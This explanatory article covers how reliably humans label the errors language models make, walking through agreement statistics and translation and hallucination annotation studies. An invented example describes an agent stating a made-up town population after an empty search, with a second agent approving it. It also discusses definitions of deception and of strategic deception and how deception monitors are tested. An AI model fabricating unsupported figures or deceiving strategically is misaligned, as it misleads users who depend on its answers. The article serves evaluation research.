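# How reliably humans can label the kind of error a language model made

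## What is someone deciding when they label a model's error?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, sometimes invent sources, make arithmetic mistakes, misread documents, or follow only part of an instruction. A model running as an agent, which plans a task and calls tools such as a search engine or a database by itself, can also pick the wrong tool or carry on after a tool has failed. Researchers and developers sort these errors into kinds because they want to know more than how often models fail. A person who sorts them is called an annotator. Each named kind is an error category, and the fixed list of categories is an error taxonomy.

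People label errors because a model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, reveals little about why each failure happened. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) point out in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* that a wrong answer on a reasoning test may come from bad formatting, a miscalculation or a fault in the test itself. Their taxonomy has 17 categories, including "Computation Error" and "Inappropriate Refusal". In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use nine categories for failed agent runs. Such lists are only useful if two people who look at the same error would give it the same label. They may not, because choosing a label usually takes more than one decision.

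### A town, an empty search and a confident number

In an invented example, a user asks an agent for the population of a small town. The agent sends the town's name to a search tool, which reports that the search ran successfully but returns no results. The agent then writes, "The town has 14,200 inhabitants." A second agent that checks answers before they go out approves the sentence, and the user reads it. The trace is the full record of the run, including its messages, reasoning, tool calls and results.

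*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar situation, using a benchmark in which the model must call a tool that never returns a usable value.

Two careful annotators, Mara and Tom, read the trace of the town's population and fill in a form.

| Judgement | Mara | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an error? | Yes | Yes |
| Where is it? | The sentence with the number | The approval |
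| What kind is it? | Fabrication | Missing check |
| How serious is it? | High | Low |
| What caused it? | The model fills gaps with plausible text | Tool failure: the search reported success and returned nothing |
| Was it intended? | Yes, this is deception | No |

Neither of them has misread anything. But even their shared "yes" depends on which standard they use. Suppose the latest census puts the town's population at exactly 14,200. The answer is then correct according to the census, but the evidence in the trace still doesn't support it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compares final answers with known facts and counts both wrong and unsupported values as fabricated. Sethi and colleagues avoid lucky guesses by making up every account, flight and patient in their test, so that a model has no real-world knowledge to draw on.

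Researchers define the location of an error in different ways. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest step that, if changed, would make the failed run succeed. If the invented number were replaced with "I found no figure", the run would succeed, provided that an honest admission counts as success. If only the true population counts, the earliest change that would fix the run may be a better search query, one step before the sentence that Mara marked. Barke and colleagues instead look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. They describe a real trace in which the earlier dataset places the error at a failed attempt to reach some documents on the web. The system recovered by switching to another agent, so Barke and colleagues place the critical failure later, where an agent tried to read a file at a path it had made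 up.

Location also has a grain. Annotators of written text often mark a span, the exact stretch of text that is wrong, and here that could be the figure alone or the whole sentence. (In software logging a "span" is one recorded step of a run, and Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) use the word that way in *TRAIL*, a collection of annotated agent traces.)

By a label, most people mean the kind of error. Barke and colleagues try to define each kind with yes/no questions. For "Invention of New Information", the labeler asks whether the claim is absent from all the evidence available up to that step, and whether the agent relied on it. Both answers are yes for the figure 14,200. For "Misinterpretation of Tool Output", the labeler asks whether the agent drew a specific inference from a relevant tool result, and whether that inference contradicts the result. If the agent had written "According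 to the search, the town has 14,200 inhabitants", a reader could answer yes to those questions as well. "System Failure" requires an explicit signal such as a timeout, so it does not fit a search that reported success, even if the search index was down.

Small changes in wording matter in other taxonomies too. Under the scheme of Sethi and colleagues, "about 14,200, though my search found nothing" would be a hedged answer, not a fabrication. Tom's complaint about the second agent falls under "Error Detection Failure" in the list by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues.

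Severity depends largely on things outside the trace. Kaynar and colleagues argue that how an agent fails matters as much as whether it fails, because whoever receives the output can recover from an honest report that the data are unavailable but not from a silent fabrication. That supports Mara's "high". Tom imagines a user settling a bet. He would probably change his answer if he imagined a planner deciding where to put a clinic, even though the trace would be the same.

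Cause is even harder to label, because it depends on runs that never happened. An annotator who blames the empty search is claiming that the agent would have answered properly with a proper result, while one who blames the model is claiming that a better model would have admitted the gap. Both claims can be true, and a single trace doesn't show what would have happened in either case. The labelling instructions in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) give a rule for choosing: "find the FIRST failure - the terminal error is only a symptom". Under this rule, the first failure is the point where the run departs from what an ideal agent would have done. An ideal agent would presumably have searched again before giving up, so the first failure comes just after the empty result, not at Tom's approval. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) instead describes each failure separately by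 who bears responsibility, the mechanism, the stage of the workflow and the capability involved. An annotator could then hold the search provider responsible and still record the mechanism as invention by the model.

The remaining question is intent, on which Mara and Tom flatly contradict each other. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as dishonesty or deception. Sethi and colleagues call a response "dishonest" if it states a value the tool result cannot support, or declines with a made-up reason. Their definition doesn't depend on what the model was trying to do, so the answer about the town's population qualifies. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false, and nothing in the trace establishes that the model made such an attempt. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang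 and colleagues, 2026) takes an intermediate position. It counts any output that systematically induces false beliefs as deception, but reserves "strategic deception" for cases with evidence that the model had an objective, represented that misleading the recipient would advance it, and chose the output on that basis.

Their example is a model that tells a user a supplement is backed by strong clinical evidence. The model may lack the facts and produce something plausible. It may have learned in training that agreement earns approval. Or it may have a goal, such as keeping the user engaged, and the user's false belief helps achieve it. All three produce the same sentence, so an annotator who sees only the sentence cannot tell them apart. A trace with written reasoning might help. If the agent in the town example had noted that the search came back empty and that a made-up figure would keep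 the user happy, Tom would find it much harder to defend his "no".

### One label or several

Mara and Tom disagree partly because the form has only one box for the kind of error. Mara has to write "fabrication" and Tom "missing check", although each might accept that the other's error is there too. Barke and colleagues allow exactly one category for the critical step, which makes the results easy to count but forces annotators to rank the errors. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, permits several labels when several failures together cause a run to fail. Deshpande and colleagues have annotators go through the trace step by step and record each error's location, category, evidence, description and impact (low, medium or high). Several labels preserve more of what the annotators saw, but they make agreement harder to define. If Mara writes "fabrication" and Tom writes "fabrication,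 missing check", somebody has to decide whether that is a match.

### How annotators produce the labels

Labelling begins with choosing what to read. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, drew simple random samples from collections of political texts. Barke and colleagues used agent runs that had already failed, and *UniACE* likewise applies its failure labels only to runs that a benchmark scored as unsuccessful. Annotators who are given only failures hardly have to make the first of the six judgements, the one Mara and Tom found easy.

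The team then needs a codebook, which gives annotators written definitions, examples and decision rules to follow. Its categories can come from theory, an existing taxonomy or the material itself. Barke and colleagues built theirs from the material. Three annotators read the runs step by step and wrote a short, plain description of every failure they found. They merged similar descriptions into categories and stopped when new runs showed no new kinds of failure. Then they froze the definitions and relabeled the earlier runs.

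A draft codebook nearly always has gaps, so the team pilots it on a small sample. Nakamura and colleagues recommend a pilot for finding common ambiguities before the main work starts. Pilots tend to reveal disputes like Mara and Tom's. One added rule would settle much of theirs, for instance: "If a tool returns nothing and the agent states a value, mark that statement as fabrication, whatever a later checker does."

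In the main round, two or more annotators label the same items independently. Discussion can lead annotators to agree through shared interpretations that aren't in the codebook, which is why Nakamura and colleagues, who did their own annotating, avoided discussing difficult cases. Annotators also need the same evidence, since someone who saw only the final sentence about the town couldn't know that the search had found nothing. The team can then compute inter-annotator agreement, which is how often annotators give the same label to the same item, usually with a coefficient such as kappa or Krippendorff's alpha that corrects for chance.

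Adjudication means settling a disagreement between annotators, either by discussion or by a further annotator's decision. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, three annotators first worked independently. They then jointly reviewed every trace that any of them had marked as uncertain, and finalised a label only when all three agreed. In a last round, each checked a portion of the others' work. Because this procedure requires unanimity, the annotators' initial disagreement has to be measured from their first-round labels rather than the final ones.

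Labeling produces a reference label, the final label that evaluators treat as correct when they score a model, a monitor or a model judge (a language model that assigns labels in place of a human). Many researchers call it a gold label, which suggests more certainty than annotators sometimes have. Several of the annotators whom Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* believed that some of their items were genuinely ambiguous, but they had to give each item a single label because the next stage of the project needed one.

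### Consistent labels and correct labels

Reliability is whether repeated or independent labelling gives the same result, for example whether Mara agrees with Tom, or with her own labels a month later. Validity is whether the label captures what it is meant to capture. Harvey and colleagues warn against treating reliability as proof of validity, since annotators can agree perfectly because they share a wrong assumption or follow a vague instruction in the same way.

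A codebook can easily make labels more reliable by making them less valid. Suppose it defines fabrication as any number in the answer that appears in no tool result. Mara and Tom would agree every time, and a short script could replace them. But the rule would also count it as fabrication when an agent looks up the populations of two towns and adds them correctly. Kaynar and colleagues had to allow for this in their automatic check on agents' answers, which recomputes totals first so that it doesn't reject correct sums as invented. A rule like "mark deception if the agent was trying to mislead" has the opposite problem, because it covers what people care about but leaves almost everything to the labeler's judgment.

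Nakamura and colleagues regard this tension as inherent in annotating text, and it affects even decisions that look technical. Harvey and colleagues interviewed a researcher who was annotating trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team labeled longer passages instead of single sentences because it expected annotators to agree more. As a result, a remark that a lawyer made three times in one exchange counted only once, although the repetition was part of what might sway a jury.

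### Who relies on the labels

Different users rely on different judgements. Benchmark builders mostly need the kind of error and its location, for example to test whether a model can find the faults in another model's trace. Developers debugging an agent use the cause to decide what to investigate. They would check the search service for a "tool failure", the model or its prompt for a "fabrication", and the second agent for a "missing check".

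A reward model learns from human judgements to score outputs, and developers use its scores to train another model. That training depends on whether annotators notice an error and how heavily they weigh it. If they prefer a confidently stated figure, such as 14,200, to an honest "I found nothing", the training will favour confident numbers.

Intent matters most to teams that test monitors, the systems that check a model's runs for misbehaviour. To find out whether a monitor detects deception, a team needs runs that it already knows are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that this requires knowing what the model believed, and that a change of context can easily alter a model's beliefs or lead it to play a role. In the example of the town's population, Mara said yes and Tom said no, so the team would have no agreed label.

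## How is agreement measured, and what does a given score mean?

One disputed trace shows what Mara and Tom disagree about, but not how often. To find that out, they have to label many errors independently. Suppose they each label the same 100 errors as either "fabrication" or "reasoning slip".

| | Tom: fabrication | Tom: reasoning slip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara: fabrication | 40 | 20 | 60 |
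| Mara: reasoning slip | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They gave the same label to 40 + 30 = 70 errors, so their raw agreement, or Po (the observed proportion), is 0.70.

That sounds decent, but they could have agreed on half of the errors without reading any of them. Mara chose "fabrication" 60% of the time and Tom 50%. If each had handed out labels at random at those rates, both would have written "fabrication" on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of the errors and "reasoning slip" on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The agreement expected by chance, Pe, is therefore 0.50. Cohen's kappa is the agreement they reached beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have reached:

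kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

Kappa is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when people compare studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that annotators who label at random, using every category equally, agree on half the items with two categories and a third with three. With the 17 categories of Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, they would agree on about 6%. Raw agreement of 70% would therefore be a much better result with that taxonomy than with Mara and Tom's two-way choice.

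### More annotators, missing labels and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa handles three or more annotators by counting the pairs who agree. If two of three annotators call an error a fabrication and the other calls it a reasoning slip, one of the three pairs agrees, and the error scores 1/3. A unanimous error scores 1, and Po is the average score across all errors. Pe comes from pooling everyone's labels, squaring each category's share and adding up the squares.

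If three annotators label ten errors, all agree on six and split two to one on four, the observed agreement (Po) is (6 + 4/3)/10 = 0.73. If 18 of their 30 labels are "fabrication" and the other 12 are all one other type, the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.44.

Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa generalises an older coefficient called Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools the annotators' labels. Cohen's formula treats Mara's more frequent use of "fabrication" as part of the chance baseline, whereas pooling counts it as disagreement. Artstein and Poesio prefer pooling for measuring reliability, since researchers usually want to know whether other annotators with the same codebook would produce the same labels. The choice rarely matters much. For Mara and Tom, Scott's pi is 0.39 and Cohen's kappa is 0.40.

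Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

In the formula for alpha, Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated for any number of annotators, even if some of them don't label every item. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) works through an example with four annotators and 12 items, where 7 of the 48 labels are missing. One item has only one label, which can't be compared with another, so the calculation uses the other 40.

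Alpha also lets the analyst choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. With unordered categories, any two different labels count as fully different. On an ordered scale, such as the low, medium and high impact that Deshpande and colleagues record, "low" against "high" can count for more than "low" against "medium". On Krippendorff's 40 labels, alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as names, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks and 0.85 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers, because the observers mostly disagreed by one step. An alpha for severity therefore means little unless the study states how it weighted disagreements.

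*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing agreement measures presented at the Language Resources and Evaluation Conference (LREC), equates alpha with Cohen's kappa when two annotators label every item with plain categories. Artstein and Poesio show that alpha in this case is strictly Scott's pi with a correction for small samples. For Mara and Tom, alpha is 0.397, and the difference from kappa is too small to notice.

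### When the category is rare

The choice of coefficient can matter a great deal when one category is rare, as deception usually is. Suppose Mara and Tom now read 100 traces and answer yes or no to "Is this deception?" Both say yes to 1 trace and no to 91, and each says yes to 4 more that the other answers no to. They agree on 92% of the traces. Each says yes to 5%, so Pe is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

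| | Fabrication or reasoning slip | Deception: yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.41 | 0.91 |

The coefficients are nearly equal on the first task but differ widely on the second. They all use the same raw agreement, so the difference comes entirely from how each one estimates chance agreement.

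*Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) introduced AC1. Gwet argues that people agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and that they guess on only some of the items. Those items can't be identified, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the labels divide. If p is the average share of "yes" labels, the estimated share of guessed items is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 at an even split and shrinks towards 0 as the labels become lopsided. A guess on a yes/no question matches half the time, so chance agreement, Pe, is 2p(1 − p). For the deception labels, p is 0.05, so the estimated share of guessed traces is 19% and chance agreement is 9.5%, compared with 90.5% under kappa. With observed agreement of 0.92, AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095), or about 0.91.

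Gwet supports the change with a table of 125 people whom two raters classified as having or lacking a trait. The raters agreed on 94% of them, but never agreed that anyone lacked the trait. Scott's pi comes out slightly below zero, which Gwet regards as a paradox. Artstein and Poesio think low values are justified in such cases because reliability, for them, means being able to tell the categories apart, and two people who give the common answer without much thought will agree nearly all the time. They also show that when a category is rare, kappa is roughly the share of one annotator's flags that the other also made. Here that share is 1 in 5, or 0.20, which is close to 0.16.

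Suppose Tom instead writes "no" on all 100 traces without opening them, while Mara still flags five. Raw agreement rises to 95% and AC1 to about 0.95, both higher than when he read the traces, while kappa falls to exactly 0. That seems a good reason not to rest a claim about a rare behaviour on AC1 alone. But the kappa of 0.16 from when Tom read the traces wouldn't show by itself that he and Mara both passed 91 of them, which matters to someone who mainly wants to know how often a second reader would overturn a label.

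Publishing the table of counts is safest, because readers can compute any coefficient from it. Agreement on "yes" and on "no" should also be reported separately. Mara and Tom wrote "yes" ten times between them, and two of those labels matched (20%). Of their 190 "no" labels, 182 matched (96%). James notes that some recent studies with very uneven categories report AC1 alongside kappa. James also cites a review of 591 language datasets, which found that many papers report kappa-type coefficients without accounting for this imbalance.

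Chance correction can also change what a study concludes. Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested whether language models could replace one of four human annotators. The annotators marked which of nine codes, such as "potential exploit is mentioned", applied to people's comments on vulnerable software. The models' raw accuracy was over 75%, but the result fell to half that value after correction for chance. Any useful code is absent from most comments, so "no" is usually correct.

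### Agreement on spans and on several labels at once

Annotators who mark spans of text can partly agree. In the sentence "The town has 14,200 inhabitants", Mara might mark only the figure and Tom all five words. If only identical spans count as a match, they score 0; if any overlap counts, they score 1. Jaccard overlap divides the number of words both marked by the number that at least one of them marked, which gives 1/5, or 0.2. Dice overlap divides twice the number of shared words by the combined length of the two spans, which gives 2/6, or 0.33. Counted over words, Dice is the same as F1, a standard score that treats one annotator's marks as the answer key for the other's. Researchers more often compute F1 over whole spans and require exact matches, which would give Mara and Tom a score of 0.

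None of these figures corrects for chance. An analyst could treat every word as a yes/no item and compute kappa, but most words in an answer aren't wrong, so the rare-category problem applies here too. Kappa also penalises near misses heavily. Artstein and Poesio imagine two people who divide a text of 50 utterances into sections and differ only in placing one boundary, by one utterance. Their raw agreement is 0.96, but the chance-corrected figure is only 0.65. Some coefficients are designed for comparing marked spans of text. One version of Krippendorff's alpha measures disagreement by the squared lengths of the parts that don't overlap. Another coefficient, gamma, pairs up the two annotators' spans as well as possible, then penalises differences in position and category.

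The choice of distance measure can greatly change an agreement score. In an experiment by Artstein and Poesio, annotators marked the stretch of dialogue that a word such as "that" referred to. For the same annotations, alpha was above 0.99 when positions were counted from the start of the dialogue, 0.12 to 0.17 when they were counted from the word itself, and 0.45 to 0.55 with measures based on shared words. The first score was so high because people usually mark something near the word, so any two marks are close together relative to the length of the dialogue. The choice of measure can also change the score for how closely annotators agree on where the errors are in a long trace.

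When annotators can give an item several labels, they may agree only in part, as with Mara's "fabrication" and Tom's "fabrication, missing check". One solution is to treat each category as a separate yes/no question and compute a kappa for each, which also shows which categories have low agreement. To get a single figure, the analyst can average the kappas, or pool them by averaging the Po values and the Pe values and computing one kappa from those two averages. If a form asked about fabrication and deception separately and produced the counts in the two examples above, the kappas would be 0.40 and 0.16. Their average is 0.28, but the pooled kappa is 0.36.

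In *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects*, Moons and Vandervieren (2025) extend pooling to any number of annotators. They cite simulations in which pooled values were closer to the true kappa than averages were. An average also can't be computed if nobody uses some category, because that category's kappa is then zero divided by zero. But pooling gives less weight to rare categories, so the pooled kappa can be respectable even when annotators barely agree on a rare category such as deception.

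The other solution is to compare whole sets of labels. Mara and Tom share one label out of two, a Jaccard overlap of 0.5. Averaging such overlaps over all items and pairs of annotators gives Po, and comparing label sets across the whole collection, regardless of item, gives Pe. An analyst can also base the distance in alpha on set overlap. The choice of overlap measure affects the score here too. Artstein and Poesio obtained 0.64 with Jaccard and 0.69 with Dice from the same labels.

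James sorts the measures by what annotators record. Applied to model errors, and with a row added for multiple labels, the choices look roughly like this:

| What annotators record | Usual measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One category per error, two annotators | Cohen's kappa | Drops when a category is rare |
| One category per error, three or more annotators | Fleiss' kappa | Same, and every item needs the same number of labels |
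| Severity grades, or labels with gaps | Krippendorff's alpha | Depends on the chosen distance |
| Spans | F1 or Dice | No correction for chance; sensitive to boundaries |
| Spans with categories | Gamma | Heavy to compute and hard to interpret |
| Several categories per error | Per-category kappa, or Jaccard overlap | A single summary figure can hide weak categories |

### Why a few traces are not enough

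Any coefficient computed from a sample is an estimate, and a small sample gives a poor one. For kappa, a common approximation of the standard error is

√(Po(1 − Po)/n) / (1 − Pe)

where n is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate.

Suppose Mara and Tom had labelled only 20 errors, in the same proportions as before, with 14 agreements (8 and 6) and 6 disagreements (4 and 2). Kappa is still 0.40. The standard error is √(0.70 × 0.30/20)/0.50, or about 0.20, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.00 to 0.80, so the result is compatible with anything from no agreement beyond chance to very good agreement. With 100 errors the interval narrows to between 0.22 and 0.58, and with 500 to between 0.32 and 0.48. To halve the interval's width, they need to label four times as many errors.

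The formula is rough for small samples, and analysts generally use bootstrapping for alpha instead. They draw items at random from the sample, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, then recompute the coefficient. They repeat this thousands of times to see how much the coefficient varies.

The problem is worse for rare categories, because the few flagged items largely determine the result. In the deception example, changing one of Tom's 200 labels could have lowered kappa from 0.16 to −0.05, if he had missed the one trace that both annotators flagged, or raised it to 0.33, if he had also flagged one of the four traces that only Mara flagged. Krippendorff, as summarised by Artstein and Poesio, recommends that each category be common enough in the sample to produce at least five agreements by chance. Two annotators who each flag 5% of traces would both flag the same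 trace by chance about once in 400, so they would need 2,000 traces to meet this recommendation.

Few teams can do that for long agent runs, and the agreement figures for MAST, a taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems, come from small samples. One option is to leave out the coefficient. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, a 2026 health-system assessment with 36 ratings, omitted kappa on the grounds that it would be more likely to mislead than to inform. Publishing the counts with a wide interval seems better, since it shows readers how uncertain the agreement estimate is.

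### Are there good and bad scores?

Many papers describe their kappa with an adjective, usually taken from the bands that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. Content analysts, who study texts by coding them, more often use Krippendorff's thresholds of 0.667 and 0.800.

| Score | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.80 | Almost perfect | Good reliability |
| 0.667 to 0.80 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only |
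| 0.61 to 0.667 | Substantial | Too low |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Too low |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Too low |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Too low |
| Below 0 | Poor | Too low |

A kappa of 0.65 is therefore "substantial" in one paper and unusable in another. Neither scale is based on a calculation of how much harm unreliable labels do. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their bands were arbitrary. Krippendorff first offered the lower threshold very cautiously, and later called even 0.800 "a pretty low standard", as quoted by Artstein and Poesio. In their own experience, only values above 0.8 ensured annotation of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose and note that researchers have built useful collections of annotated dialogue with values around 0.7.

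Kappa also depends on how common the error is, even when the annotators' accuracy stays the same. If two annotators are each right about 90% of the time, both on traces that contain a given error and on traces that don't, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of traces however common the error is. By Gwet's formulas, their kappa is 0.64 if half of the traces contain the error but only 0.25 if 5% do. On Landis and Koch's scale, the same two people's agreement would be "substantial" in the first case and "fair" in the second.

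The bands suit other coefficients even less. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1, where they would call agreement with Tom "almost perfect" even in the example where he never opened a trace. James finds no standard scale for span measures. A threshold makes more sense when a team bases it on how the labels will be used. For example, someone estimating whether fabrication is more common than reasoning slips can tolerate disagreements that would be unacceptable in the reference labels for a monitor.

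### From agreement to accuracy

People often read high agreement as a sign that the labels are correct. Under strong assumptions it is possible to work out how correct. Suppose every item has one right answer, yes or no, and two annotators are each right with probability a, whatever the answer is. If their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Po = a² + (1 − a)²

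This is a special case of an equation in Gwet. If they agree on 80% of the items, solving for a gives (1 + √0.6)/2, so each is right about 89% of the time. (The equation has a second solution, 11%, for annotators who are nearly always wrong.) When they agree, the shared label is right about 98% of the time. If their accuracy differs, 80% agreement could mean that Mara is always right and Tom is right 80% of the time.

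The equation assumes that annotators make errors independently, which is false when they share a bias. For example, the codebook counts any number absent from the tool results as a fabrication. Suppose that 20 of 100 answers contain a correctly calculated total that appears in no tool result. Mara and Tom both follow the rule and mislabel all 20. They judge the other 80 independently and agree on 60 of them. They therefore agree on 80 of the 100 answers, and the equation again gives an accuracy of 89%. But agreement on 60 of the 80 implies that each annotator labels only about 68 of those correctly. Since both are wrong on the other 20, their real accuracy is about 68%. When they agree, the label is right only 73% of the time.

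An agreement score alone can't show whether annotators share the same bias or mistake. Artstein and Poesio observe that agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from people with opposite leanings. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both say "buy", the advice deserves more trust than if two optimists say it. Similarly, a "deception" label is more convincing if an annotator who readily suspects models and one who seldom does both choose it. Adding annotators makes it less likely that everyone happens to misread the codebook in the same way, but it doesn't help if the codebook itself is wrong. The usual statistical methods for estimating each annotator's error rates from the labels assume that annotators make mistakes independently.

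A team can detect a bias that its annotators share only if it knows the correct labels for some items from another source. Sethi and colleagues, for example, used invented accounts and flights, so any balance or departure time that the model stated as fact had to be made up, whatever the annotators thought.

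## How well do people agree on errors in a written answer?

People have been marking and classifying model errors for longer in machine translation than in any other field. Most of this work uses Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a 2014 scheme that Freitag and colleagues adapted for machine translation in 2021. An annotator reads a passage beside its translation, marks each span that is wrong, picks a category such as "Accuracy/Mistranslation" or "Fluency/Grammar", and grades the error as major or minor. A formula then calculates the overall score by adding 5 points for each major error, 1 for each minor error and 0.1 for punctuation. Error Span Annotation (ESA), a newer and cheaper scheme, keeps the spans and severities but drops the categories, and its annotators enter the overall score themselves.

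### Translation errors

Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how well human annotators agree under both schemes. Their data come from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that runs competitions. The MQM labels are from 2023 and cover English to German and Chinese to English, with three independent rounds of annotation per passage. The ESA labels are from 2025 and cover 14 language pairs.

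| What has to match | MQM, F1 | ESA, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spans that share at least one character | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| The characters marked | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Overlapping spans that both call major | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Overlapping spans that both call minor | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Passages that both call error-free | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Even on the most lenient measure, only about half of the errors that one annotator marks overlap with anything that another marked. Almaghout and colleagues note that the organisers of WMT's 2025 competition for evaluation methods found a similar result, with a character-level F1 of 47% for people and 9% to 13% for the best automatic systems.

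*MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) reports lower agreement, between 0.31 and 0.35, for news texts from the same 2023 competition. Inexperience can't be the reason, because the annotators were professional translators who do MQM regularly. Much of the gap probably comes from how agreement is scored. Riley and colleagues give only half credit when two annotators mark the same character but assign different severities, while the character measure in the table ignores severity.

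The table also allows a rough estimate of agreement on severity. If nearly every span is either major or minor, a combined figure for "same place, same severity" must lie between the two severity rows. Dividing it by the figure for overlap suggests that MQM annotators who found the same error gave it the same severity between 65% and 88% of the time. For ESA the range is 51% to 71%, and the lower end is close to the 50% expected from choosing between two grades at random.

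Agreement on the kind of error, measured by F1, varies a lot between categories. It is highest for mistranslation (0.37) and omission (0.36), followed by punctuation (0.28), awkward wording (0.19), grammar (0.18), spelling (0.14), wording that doesn't suit the context (0.07) and register, or level of formality (0). The low score for spelling is odd, since few people would argue about whether a word is misspelled. A match requires two annotators to both notice the error and give it the same label, and F1 doesn't show whether one missed the error or they labelled it differently.

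An experiment by Riley and colleagues suggests that much of the disagreement comes from overlooking errors. They gave translators a completed set of marks and asked them to delete, change or add whatever they thought necessary, without telling them who had made the marks. Translators who were reviewing their own earlier work kept 81% to 83% of their marks unchanged, but also added new ones amounting to 30% to 41% of the original number. People who find that many more errors on a second look will have missed different errors from their colleagues on the first. But oversight can't explain all the disagreement. When the researchers compared two sets of marks that had both been through a second look, character F1 rose only from 0.31 to 0.36 for Chinese to English, and from 0.32 to 0.39 for English to German.

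The lowest MQM agreement figure in the table is for whether a passage contains any error, which seems like the easiest question. Almaghout and colleagues attribute this to the length of the passages, many of which run to several paragraphs, and to disagreement over whether small imperfections count. Error-free passages are therefore rare, which lowers the agreement figure.

Disagreement about individual errors carries over into the scores. For nearly all language pairs and types of text, Krippendorff's alpha for the ESA scores is below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff set for drawing even tentative conclusions. Agreement on the MQM scores is no better. Almaghout and colleagues doubt that the threshold is realistic for such a subjective task. Agreement is also limited when the scores are used to rank translations. When Riley and colleagues used them to determine whether one translation was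 better than, worse than or equal to another, two annotators' scores gave the same answer for only 53% to 58% of pairs.

English to Egyptian Arabic is an exception, with alpha above 0.90 in every type of text. Annotators agreed because about 60% of the translations were conspicuously in Modern Standard Arabic instead, and the instructions were to give any translation in the wrong variety a zero. In a separate set of web pages, alpha was negative or close to zero for English to Hindi and English to Thai. The researchers suspected a problem with one of the two rounds of human labels rather than with the languages, because a model agreed much better with one round than with the other.

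### Is the answer wrong at all?

Outside translation, much of the recent work on labelling concerns hallucinations, statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. The simplest task is to give a yes or no for a whole answer, and people can do that well. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) took 300 questions from three public collections and had three small open models answer each one, for a total of 900 answers. One annotator labelled all 900. A second independently labelled 300, and the two agreed on 271 (90.3%), with a kappa of 0.81 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.88).

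The kappa of 0.81 measures agreement on one carefully specified definition of hallucination, and the annotators had a good deal of help in applying it. The models could write at most 96 or 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so there was little to check. Each question came with a short reference answer, and the annotators could look up anything it didn't settle. The instructions also covered some likely disputes. If the reference answer is "Paris", then "Paris, the capital of France" is fine because the added detail is true, but "Paris, founded in 1887" is a hallucination even though the main answer is right. "I am not sure" is unhelpful but not a hallucination. Under a stricter definition, which counts anything the reference doesn't support, "Paris, the capital of France" would also be a hallucination.

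Agreement was lowest for TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The annotators disagreed on 14 of the 99 answers, and kappa was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for trivia questions and 0.83 for questions that require combining several facts. Lower agreement on TruthfulQA is plausible because a misconception is often a half-truth, but with about 100 answers in each group, the intervals overlap widely.

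The second annotator labeled only a third of the 900 answers, so the other 600 have one person's label. The equation that links agreement to accuracy assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, 90.3% agreement means each annotator was right about 95% of the time, so around 45 of the 900 labels would be wrong. Valjakka and colleagues say the labels aren't free of error, and any errors affect the scores of detectors tested on them.

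### What kind of hallucination is it?

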